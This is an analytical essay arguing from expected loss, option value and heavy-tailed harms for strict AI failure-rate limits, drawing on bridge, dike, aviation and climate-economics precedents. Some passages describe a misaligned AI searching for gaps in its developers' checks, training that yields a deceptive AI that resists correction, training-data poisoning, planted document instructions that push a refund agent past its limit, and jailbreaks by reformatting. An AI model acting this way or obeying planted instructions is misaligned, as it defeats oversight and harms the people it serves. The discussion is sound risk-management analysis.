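# Irreversibility and Option Value: The Expected-Value Case for Demanding Robust AI

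## Strict requirements on a system and pessimism about risk

A robustness requirement sets a maximum rate at which a system may fail badly, including on unusual or hostile inputs. Engineers have long designed bridges and aircraft to such limits, and AI developers and governments are now discussing them for AI systems. The limits can be very strict, and a developer who must show fewer than one serious failure in a million uses may have to spend a great deal on testing or keep a useful product off the market.

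Some people who ask for strict limits on AI do not expect disaster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people can overcome the risks of powerful AI if they act decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good". In the same essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposed that governments regulate the most capable models much as aviation authorities regulate airplanes. Outside testers would examine each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release that presented unacceptable risks.

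Amodei's optimism depends partly on caution, since the odds are good only if people act carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change that chance. A more puzzling case is someone who thinks a particular AI system would probably be fine with no requirement at all, but still demands that it almost never fail badly. Holding both views can be reasonable, and the arguments for doing so predate AI.

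### Two meanings of "worst-case"

Part of the confusion between strict requirements and pessimism comes from two uses of "worst-case". A system has worst-case robustness if it behaves acceptably on every input in a stated class, not only on typical ones. Worst-case reasoning is a way of deciding that ranks options by their worst possible outcome and ignores how likely that outcome is.

In a post on finding bugs in learned models, DeepMind (2019) defined robustness as acceptably high performance even in the worst case, in contrast to the average performance measured on an ordinary test set. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Under this definition, a robustness claim has to identify the system, the conditions and the criteria for acceptance,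 because evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another. For example, a program that reads blurred X-rays correctly may still fail on X-rays from an unfamiliar machine. A requirement that a system perform acceptably on "every input" therefore refers to every input in a specified class.

Probabilistic robustness, as Robey (2025) calls it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, is a middle ground between good average behaviour and good behaviour on every input. It requires a system to withstand changes to its inputs with high probability. Part of the motive is that ordinary training yields accurate but brittle models, while training against the worst possible change to each input tends to yield overly conservative ones. A robustness requirement that permits a small rate of failure is of this kind, and it approaches worst-case robustness as the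 permitted rate falls toward zero.

The best-known form of worst-case reasoning is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet; option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B whatever the odds, although A might be the better choice if the bullet were a one-in-ten-million chance and the slap nearly certain. Sunstein accepts the rule in some cases where nobody can assign probabilities and caution costs little. As a general guide to regulation, however, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea because it is likely to reduce well-being. The same article adds that when a worst case is very bad and not improbable, conventional cost-benefit analysis may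 also favour eliminating it. The same strict policy can therefore follow from either maximin or cost-benefit analysis.

### A bridge and an encryption scheme

Cost-benefit analysis can lead to strict safety requirements, as it does in structural engineering. In *Target Reliability*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) recommends limits on the yearly probability of failure that range from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000,000. Main bridges, hospitals and high-rise buildings are in the class whose failure would have large consequences. For that class, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 where extra safety is expensive, 1 in 200,000 where its cost is normal, and 1 in 1,000,000 where it is cheap.

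An engineer who used worst-case reasoning would have no use for those three figures, because the worst outcome, a collapse with people on the bridge, is the same in all of them and only the cost of preventing it differs. JCSS also recommends a lower reliability class where loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in many earthquake designs, because high reliability then costs too much. It recommends a higher one for parts that would break suddenly, because people would have no visible warning and so no time to act. JCSS concedes that the best level becomes more controversial once lives are at stake, because someone must then decide how much to spend per life saved. The general principle is still well established in the field. *Reliability Requirements*, a text on structural design, presents Bayesian decision theory as the rational foundation for engineering decisions, with simpler rules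 standing in for it in daily practice. The theory weighs outcomes by their probabilities and updates those probabilities on evidence.

An engineer can set strict requirements without being pessimistic about risk. A bridge with a constant 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year has about a 99% chance of standing for a century. An engineer can believe that and still reject the design, because another design would cut the risk of failure over the century from about 1% to about 0.05% for a modest extra cost.

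Encryption comes closer to strict worst-case robustness. Cryptographers want a scheme that gives every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power at most a negligible chance of breaking it. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines someone objecting that it is unrealistically pessimistic to design for an eavesdropper who reads everything. The cryptographer can agree that probably nobody is listening and still make the assumption, because it is a convenient way to pose the problem and a scheme that is secure against a constant eavesdropper is also secure against an occasional one.

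Bruce Schneier, who designed the Blowfish cipher, wants systems that withstand the worst case but rejects worst-case thinking as a rule for policy. A cipher designer looks for any attack that works, however obscure. But Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects to basing public policy on imagined catastrophes, because they are "only half of the cost-benefit equation". Worst-case thinking can also support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant could melt down, but a country without the plant could run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

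### Expected loss, priors and irreversible steps

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers needed to run it. The expected loss from publishing is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If publication carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage and no other risk, the expected loss is $10 million.

The company's prior is the probability it assigns to disaster before it sees new evidence, perhaps based on the record of similar releases. The prior is pessimistic if it is higher than the evidence supports, for example if that record supports 1 in 1,000 but the company starts from 1 in 10.

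An irreversible loss is one that later decisions cannot undo without unacceptable sacrifice. If a company publishes an AI model's weights and strangers copy them, the company cannot get the copies back. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. A company that withholds the weights this year can still publish them next year. Economists use the narrower term quasi-option value for the extra value of delaying an irreversible step when relevant information will arrive before the next decision.

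Suppose publication would bring the company and everyone else a total gain of $2 million. With an expected loss of $10 million, publication is a bad bet, even though the company is 99.9% sure that nothing will go wrong. If the possible damage were only $1 million, the expected loss would be $1,000 and publication would be a good bet. The probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so the company's decision changes without the company becoming any more or less optimistic.

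*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides AI settings by their stakes. In low-stakes settings no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, while in high-stakes settings catastrophic outcomes are possible and avoiding worst-case failures becomes important. The distinction depends on how bad a single failure could be, so a system can belong in the high-stakes group even if its failures are very unlikely.

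### Reasons for assuming the worst in alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often assume that something will go as badly as it can. In the 2021 post, which he wrote after noticing a mistake in one of his own arguments, Shlegeris mainly argues that people conflate several different reasons for making that assumption. Some of the reasons are claims about how likely the bad outcome is. Others are choices about what to work on, which a person can accept while thinking the bad outcome improbable.

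| Reason for assuming the worst | Kind of reason | Shlegeris's reply to "that is far-fetched", in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | Claim about probability | The action is odd, but a powerful process is selecting for actions like it |
| Most of the available candidates are bad | Claim about probability | It is about as bad as I say, so let us argue about the actual distribution |
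| You want a general solution | Choice about where to work | Agreed, but a solution to this case is likely to work whatever the facts turn out to be |
| You want the largest marginal impact | Choice about where to work | Agreed, but effort makes the most difference in these cases |
| Many small things could go wrong | Some of both | This one probably will not happen, but it is still worth preventing |

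The mistake concerned the first two rows. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, may search for any gap in their checks, and a single gap may be enough, so closing only some of them achieves little. The training procedure adjusts a model step by step to improve its score and is not designed to produce a misaligned model, so the risk from training depends on how common misaligned models are among those it might find. Shlegeris observes that if half of those models were aligned, the chance of survival would be half.

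Cryptographers set strict requirements because they want a general solution. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a similar approach to AI in *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano proposes a training method, looks for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and discards the method if he finds one. The story need not be likely. Christiano writes that one such failure is "far from certain" and might take a long time to arrive. The stricter requirement can make the work easier, because thinking of a single failure is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passes. Other researchers doubt that the approach suits machine learning, where worst-case assumptions often make a problem impossible to solve.

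For the argument from marginal impact, Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the gap between researchers' progress and the difficulty of the problem. The slope of that curve, in its standard form, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same small advance raises the chance of success roughly 25 times as much at even odds. An optimist who puts the chance of doom well below half should therefore concentrate on situations worse than the one they expect, while a pessimist who puts it above half should concentrate on better ones. This assumes that other things are equal. If everyone else is already working on the even-odds cases, effort may do more good on the harder ones.

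The last row of the table concerns the combined probability of many unlikely scenarios. Shlegeris does not think it likely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI system's training data and poison it, but guesses that there are about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. This is a claim about probability, separate from the decision to spend a person's time on any one small item. Shlegeris credits Ryan Greenblatt with another reason, also a claim about probability, that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

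Someone setting a robustness requirement can use a claim about the probability of failure to calculate expected loss, and can revise that claim in light of evidence. Christiano's method is a research strategy and doesn't supply such a probability. It may be an excellent way to look for new training techniques, but it gives a regulator no reason to treat an unlikely failure as a likely one.

### From the puzzle to a requirement

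The thesis to test is that high stakes, irreversibility and the prospect of learning more can justify a strict requirement, even at probabilities of disaster that an optimist accepts. It would fail if the benefits lost to caution were larger than the harm avoided, if people could easily reverse most failures, or if the harms came to light only through use. It would also fail if the strictness depended on a probability that somebody had raised without evidence.

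The thesis fits at least some technical work on alignment. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is "acceptably small". This leaves open how small is acceptable, which has to be decided outside the model.

Anyone who sets or judges such a requirement must say what counts as a serious failure and on which class of inputs, then compare the loss from a failure with the benefit of using the system to find a permitted failure rate. They must check whether rare, enormous harms make up most of the average loss, because a typical failure is then a poor guide. They must estimate the value of the options lost through any irreversible step, and ask whether the missing information will arrive with time or only through use. They also need to estimate how often people could stop or undo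 a failure in time, and how much loss caution causes, including to people who go without a useful system. Then they must decide what evidence would show that the system meets the limit, and check the whole calculation for any place where they counted a worst case without weighting it by its probability.

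## From expected loss to a permitted failure rate

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as making payments or changing software, would bring $1 billion a year in benefits. Suppose also that a serious failure would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. These invented figures are enough to calculate how rarely the agent must fail.

### The break-even rate

If a year of use brings a benefit b and carries a probability p of a catastrophe with loss L, the expected net gain is b − pL. This is positive only if p is less than b/L. With a benefit of $1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even failure rate is 1 in 1,000 a year. If the agent takes 10 million actions a year and each is equally risky, that comes to about 1 in 10 billion per action.

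An agent with a 1-in-500 chance of catastrophe would fail this test, although it would very probably get through the year safely.

The formula assumes that the benefit arrives even in a year with a catastrophe. If the catastrophe wiped out the benefit too, the limit would be b/(b + L), or 1 in 1,001, barely below 1 in 1,000. The choice of whose losses to count in L matters far more. A company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion. If it also collected the whole benefit, its private break-even rate would be 1 in 100, ten times the rate for society. The company could then want to deploy an agent that everyone else should want it to hold back, even if they all agreed about the risk.

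*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and struggles with harms nobody can quantify. This is a good reason not to trust the exact figure. Estimates of what a catastrophe would cost can differ by a factor of 100, and if L lay anywhere between $100 billion and $10 trillion, the break-even rate would lie between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. But the calculation can settle some cases even when its inputs are rough. Across that whole range, an agent with a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe would fail the test and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance would pass.

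### The rate at which more safety stops paying

Break-even is a poor target. An agent that only just meets it is expected to do as much harm as good, so nobody gains on average from deploying it. If making the agent safer takes few resources, the developer should make it much safer than break-even requires.

Suppose the agent starts with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe a year, and each c = $10 million of yearly safety spending divides that chance by e (about 2.72). If the developer spends x a year, the probability of catastrophe is p = 0.01 × e^(−x/c), and the agent's net value is b − pL − x. One more dollar of spending cuts the expected loss by pL/c dollars, so the developer should keep spending until p falls to c/L, where an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Here, c/L is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in a trillion per action.

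| Chance of catastrophe per year | Safety spending | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (start) | $0 | $10 billion | −$9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (break-even) | $23 million | $1 billion | −$23 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $46 million | $100 million | $854 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (optimum) | $69 million | $10 million | $921 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $92 million | $1 million | $907 million |

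Net value is negative at the break-even failure rate b/L because that formula omits the $23 million cost of reaching that rate. Including this cost moves the true break-even rate slightly, to about 1 in 1,020.

The table also gives someone unsure of the numbers a reason to lean towards strictness, even without a pessimistic prior. A limit ten times too lax costs $67 million a year more than the optimum, while one ten times too strict costs $14 million more. The difference arises because expected loss grows in proportion to p, while the cost of safety grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

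The benefit b determines whether to deploy the agent at all, but it does not appear in c/L. At the optimum, safety spending and the remaining expected loss add up to $79 million a year, so an agent that brought only $50 million in benefits would not be worth deploying at any failure rate.

The weakest assumption is that each division of the failure rate by e costs the same. The first improvements to a system may be easy and the later ones very hard. If each step cost $1 billion, the formula would give 1 in 1,000 as the best rate, but reaching it would cost $2.3 billion a year and the developer should abandon the agent. JCSS makes a similar allowance when it sets laxer limits for buildings where extra safety is expensive.

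Dutch engineers have used this kind of calculation since the 1950s. In February 1953 a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the government appointed a commission to prevent another. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, Van Dantzig (1956) calculated for the commission how high the dikes should be. In tide records from Hook of Holland, the chance of a flood above a given height appeared to fall exponentially with the height. This is the same assumption as in the agent example, with metres of dike in place of dollars.

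TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the commission's figures for South Holland. Every 0.33 metres of extra height divided the chance of flooding by e and cost about 13.2 million guilders. Because a dike lasts for many years, Van Dantzig's method converts this into a yearly cost of about 200,000 guilders, using an interest rate of 1.5% after allowing for economic growth. Dividing that by the 24.2 billion guilders of damage from a flood gives an optimal flooding probability of about 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000, a year. To reach it, the dikes would have had to rise from 3.25 metres to 5.83.

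Van Dantzig knew that many of his inputs were doubtful. When he set each one to its most unfavourable realistic value, the answer was 6.73 metres, but he called that combination "rather pessimistic" and settled on roughly 6 metres.

Politicians later chose a laxer standard, a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year. The model also covered only water coming over the top of the dikes, which can fail in other ways, for example when the soil gives way. According to TU Delft, river dikes built for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100 a year. Since 2017 the Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself. An AI developer who sets a limit for one type of failure could similarly overlook the others.

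Eijgenraam and Morks (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, corrected the method for a country that is getting richer. As the property behind a dike grows in value, the key variable is the expected yearly loss rather than a fixed failure probability. Similarly, if the agent took on more important work and the possible loss doubled to $2 trillion, the optimal failure probability would fall to 1 in 200,000, while the expected loss at that optimum would stay at $10 million. A limit that was right at launch can therefore become too lax as people come to rely on a system.

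### Failure, harm and severity

So far every serious failure has led to a catastrophe. In practice an agent might try to make a disastrous payment and the bank might block it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, uses a formula that separates these events:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm

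The formula comes from *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). In R-BED, all three quantities describe a whole configured system (a model with its tools, permissions and safeguards) over a stated unit of use, such as one transaction. Changing the agent's permissions can therefore change the expected loss even if the model stays the same.

Each quantity needs its own evidence. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. To estimate the probability of failure, testers run the agent on inputs like those it will receive in use. They plant instructions in documents that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 trials it attempts a refund above its limit. To estimate the probability of harm given failure, they force the agent to attempt such refunds and count how many go through. None of 25 do, but with so few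 trials the true rate could still be almost 14%. After the company adds a check on its payment server, none of 60 go through, which lowers the upper bound to 6%. Establishing rates as low as the ones in this section takes far more evidence.

Assessing severity requires evidence about consequences, such as how many people a failure affects, for how long, and how much worse off they are than they would have been without the AI system. Srivastava does not price harms such as lost dignity or add them to financial losses. A cost-benefit limit like the one derived above covers only losses that someone has priced.

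The permitted failure rate now depends on the safeguards. If they stop 99 of every 100 disastrous attempts, an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such an attempt each year has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Reducing the chance of an attempt lowers expected loss as much as reducing the chance that the safeguards miss it by the same factor, so a developer should buy whichever reduction is cheaper. Srivastava and Sah derive the general rule that the last dollar spent on preventing failures should reduce expected loss by as much as the last dollar spent on containing them. They also argue that developers spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. That is plausible, but their results are theoretical and they leave empirical testing to later work.

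Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty software on August 1, 2012. The software reactivated old code and traded automatically for 45 minutes before people stopped it, and the firm lost $440 million. The case is a good illustration of a failure with almost nothing to contain it, but a bad source of probabilities. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum exposure, adjust for the level of automation, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But expected loss is an average over all the outcomes that could have happened, so it can't be calculated from one loss. The firm could have lost the same $440 million that day if the chance of failure had been 1%.

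### Repeated use and identical copies

If each of n uses has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When this chance is small, it is close to n × p, so 10 million actions at 1 in 10 billion each produce a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. At a failure rate of one in a million, the same 10 million actions would cause ten catastrophes on average, and the chance of avoiding any catastrophe would be about 1 in 22,000.

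Independence is a doubtful assumption for software. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a dangerous error in a given year. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one hospital has an error, and practically no chance that they all do. But the copies share the same weights and therefore the same weak spots. In the extreme case, an event such as a new format for patient records triggers the error either at every hospital or at none. Then there is a 99.9% chance of a year without errors and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 hospitals have one at the same time.

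Both cases average one error a year, but their expected losses are equal only if 1,000 simultaneous errors do 1,000 times as much damage as one. They would probably do more, because a hospital in trouble could no longer send its patients to another hospital. Real copies fall between the two cases, since hospitals use them differently and most language models have some randomness in their output.

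Shared weak spots also make one copy less useful for checking another. Two independent checks that each miss 1 error in 1,000 will both miss only 1 in a million, but if the second is a copy of the first, both may miss the same 1 in 1,000. Srivastava therefore recommends assuming that failures overlap as much as their individual rates allow, unless there is evidence of independence. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both could fail together as often as 10% of the time, whereas multiplying the two rates would give 2%. Using this cautious bound at every step of a calculation may produce a failure rate well above the one the evidence supports.

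### When somebody chooses the inputs

Suppose one possible input in a billion makes the agent do something disastrous. If the agent receives 10 million random inputs a year, the yearly risk is about 1%. Now add an attacker who has an even chance of finding such an input within the year. The risk rises to about 50%, although the share of disastrous inputs is still one in a billion. With $1 trillion at stake, the expected loss rises from about $10 billion to about $500 billion.

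Expected loss is an average over the inputs that people will send, and some people choose their inputs to cause harm. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from misuse separately, as the probability of an attempt times the probability that it succeeds times the severity if it does. If an attempt is certain, the 1-in-100,000 target allows the attacker at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. An attacker can try many inputs, learn from each response, and needs only one that works. To keep the chance of success that low, the agent has to behave acceptably on almost every input the attacker could find, so even a target for average loss requires something close to worst-case robustness.

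Removing half of the disastrous inputs would halve the risk from random use, but it might do little against an attacker who can search for twice as long. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after trivial changes to the format. If each reformatted request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 of them would succeed about 64% of the time.

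The attacker could also be a misaligned AI. Shlegeris argued that such an AI might search for gaps in its developers' checks, and the same arithmetic would apply to that search.

The argument depends on how likely an attack is. If there were a 10% chance that anyone would try, the risk from attack would be 5%, still five times the risk from random use. If only a few trusted employees could reach the agent and the chance of an attempt were 1 in 100,000, the risk from attack would be 5 in a million, and ordinary use would be the main danger. Someone who assumes an attacker without asking whether one is likely is back to worst-case reasoning. This probability can also change after deployment, because a more capable agent may attract more attackers and better safeguards may deter some.

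### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators have set failure rates this low for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its limits for airliners on how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), official guidance that replaced a version from 1988, gives these maximum rates, each of them an order of magnitude and an average per flight-hour:

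| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step in severity. If each step also made a failure 100 times as costly, the expected loss at the limit would be the same in every row, which is roughly what the c/L formula would produce. The FAA traces its numbers to the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s, rather than to a calculation of expected loss. Those authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that airplane systems caused 10% of them, or one per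 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, so each was allowed one per billion flight-hours.

So the famous figure came from an existing accident rate and two rough assumptions. If the British had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit would have been 1 in 10 billion. The FAA has kept the number because the safety of airplanes in service has remained acceptable. The agent's optimum of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1.1 in a billion per hour of continuous operation, but its closeness to the aviation limit is a coincidence of the invented inputs. Aviation does show that an industry can work with very strict limits that depend on severity.

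The FAA also warns against relying on the number alone. If experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated rate below 1 in a billion is not enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it seems. This rule resembles worst-case reasoning, but the FAA also urges caution about calculated rates because data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. Engineers must also check that failures they treat as independent are independent, since one design flaw or maintenance error can disable a part and its backup together.

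The FAA's 2024 rule *System Safety Assessments* added a limit for cases where a backup may already have failed unnoticed. Under the guidance, the chance that such a hidden fault is present should be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the chance of the further failure that would then cause a catastrophe should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. The two failures together must still meet the overall limit of 1 in a billion.

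AI has no comparable standard. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the developers of the most capable AI models with aviation and the British nuclear industry. In the nuclear case, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. These thresholds can show that a model could help someone cause a disaster but not how likely the disaster is, and a permitted failure rate requires both.

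Levy and Perl find that no major framework for regulating AI, including the European Union's AI Act, gives a number for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a permitted failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and that statistical tests then check whether the system stays within that limit. As in aviation, their method treats failures as random events, and it does not cover deliberate attacks. For the agent in this section, the method could address the 1% risk from ordinary inputs but not the 50% risk from an attacker.

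## When rare, very large harms dominate the average

The calculations for the AI agent treated every catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss. Real failures vary in size, and a few enormous ones can make up most of the expected loss. A permitted failure rate based on ordinary failures would then be far too lax.

### The Pareto law

A loss is heavy-tailed if its very large values are common enough to make up much of the average. Economists and insurers often describe such losses with the Pareto law, under which the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

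P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, a loss above $100 million is a tenth as likely as one above $10 million. If a is 3, it is a thousandth as likely. A lower exponent means a heavier tail.

When a is above 1, the average loss is a·m/(a − 1), and losses above any higher threshold t average a·t/(a − 1). The worst fraction q of failures are those with losses above m·q^(−1/a). Their share of the total expected loss is q times their average loss, divided by the average loss across all failures, which simplifies to q^(1 − 1/a).

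Suppose each serious failure of the agent costs at least $1 million:

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | 5% |
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 10% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% |

The median failure costs almost the same in the first row as in the last, so an engineer can learn little from a typical failure about which case applies. With $1 billion a year in benefits and an average loss of $11 million, the agent breaks even at about 91 failures a year. Someone who used the median loss instead would permit more than 500 a year.

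The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found an even wider gap in data breaches. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the average breach cost $19 million, but that 90% of breaches cost less than that and the median was about $200,000.

Averaging a sample of failures often underestimates the expected loss. Suppose a tester draws 100 failures from the Pareto law with an exponent of 1.1. Half the time, no loss in the sample exceeds $92 million, although losses above that amount account for 64% of the expected loss. Those samples average about $4 million, little more than a third of the true average. The other half average about $18 million, largely because a few of them contain enormous losses. Even if the tester draws 10,000 failures, the half of the samples with the smaller maximum losses average only $6.4 million.

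A requirement on average performance has a related weakness. A developer who must halve the number of failures may find it easiest to fix the less severe half. At an exponent of 1.1, that would remove only 6% of the expected loss, while preventing the worst 1% of failures would remove 66% and barely change the failure rate. Separate limits for each level of severity, like the FAA's, avoid this problem.

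Heavy tails matter because they make the average loss hard to estimate from typical failures or modest samples. Once a developer knows that average, heavy tails make no further difference to the expected loss in dollars.

### Estimating the exponent

The tail exponent describes how losses vary in size, and a person's general optimism or pessimism about AI is not evidence of its value. An optimist who expects very few failures may find that the costs of those failures have an exponent of 1.1, and a pessimist who expects many may find an exponent of 3.

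Statisticians usually estimate the exponent from the largest losses in a data set. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the Hill method, in which a statistician might take the top 1–5% of losses, divide each by the smallest of that group, average the logarithms of the ratios, and take the reciprocal. This gives an exponent of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

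Estimates of the tail index are often imprecise. If the top 50 of 1,000 losses give an estimate of 1.1, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.4. Across that range, the chance that a loss of at least $1 million exceeds $1 trillion varies from about 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 250 million. Designers of dams and dikes face the same problem when they extrapolate to floods larger than any on record. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) develops more cautious estimators in response to this problem.

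The interval also includes exponents of 1 or less, where the average is infinite and the formula for it no longer applies. At an exponent of exactly 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute as much to the average as those between $10 million and $100 million, and every further tenfold band contributes the same amount. Below 1, each larger band contributes more than the last. Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite, but they defend infinite-average models because these often fit the data better and because the average of a real sample may keep growing as the sample grows.

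### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss can be infinite even if the underlying risk appears to have a thin tail. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

Weitzman starts with consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, then Y = ln C is the growth between them. People are risk-averse, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more when they have less. In a common utility function, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves.

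Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve and forecasters know its standard deviation s. As a collapse in consumption becomes more severe, its probability then shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

Now suppose the forecasters have to estimate s from n observations. They begin with a prior proportional to s^(−k), which gives some weight to every value of s, however large, and update it on the data. To predict Y, they average the bell curves for all values of s, weighted by the updated probabilities. The result is a Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre.

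With ten observations and a standard prior, the chance of a result ten estimated standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 1.3 million. If the forecasters had known the standard deviation exactly, the chance would have been about 1 in 100 billion trillion.

As Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low Y shrinks only as a power. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. The expected loss of utility is also infinite if η is above 1. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data the tail still shrinks as a power.

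Weitzman next sets a minimum level of consumption, the point at which civilization as we know it ends. In the model, the more people value avoiding that end, the closer this minimum is to zero. The theorem shows that as the minimum approaches zero, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit. This holds for any fixed amount of data and for many starting distributions besides the bell curve.

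### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), which distinguishes two kinds of "tail dominance". Under weak tail dominance, rare events strongly affect the answer, but the answer settles as analysts include rarer and rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, it never settles. Planners in an earthquake zone would face strong tail dominance if they kept moving buildings further from the fault each time they considered a rarer earthquake.

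A heavy tail produces this result only if η is also large enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, 1/C follows a Pareto law with exponent a. For η above 1, the loss of utility grows like (1/C)^(η − 1), so its average is infinite only if η is at least 1 + a. To estimate a, Nordhaus used 6,543 overlapping observations of ten-year changes in output per person, from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was 4.22 for declines of more than about 15% and 2.36 for those above 70%. Even with the lower estimate, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 3.36, well above Weitzman's value of 2.

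This is good evidence that ordinary wars and depressions do not make the expected loss infinite, but weaker evidence about the end of civilization, which has no example in the data. The exponent also fell among the worst disasters, where Nordhaus had few observations, many of them from Liberia.

Nordhaus also rejects the idea that people know nothing beyond a sample of observations. He thinks physics and 400,000 years of ice-core records suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. A firm limit of this kind rules out strong tail dominance. Weitzman had already replied that a limit on temperature would not limit the uncertainty about damage, because nobody knows what very high temperatures would do to human welfare.

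Nordhaus also objects to utility functions that treat losing all consumption as infinitely bad, because they imply that society should give up most of its income to remove even the tiniest chance of that outcome. Treating the outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad avoids this conclusion and keeps the expected loss finite.

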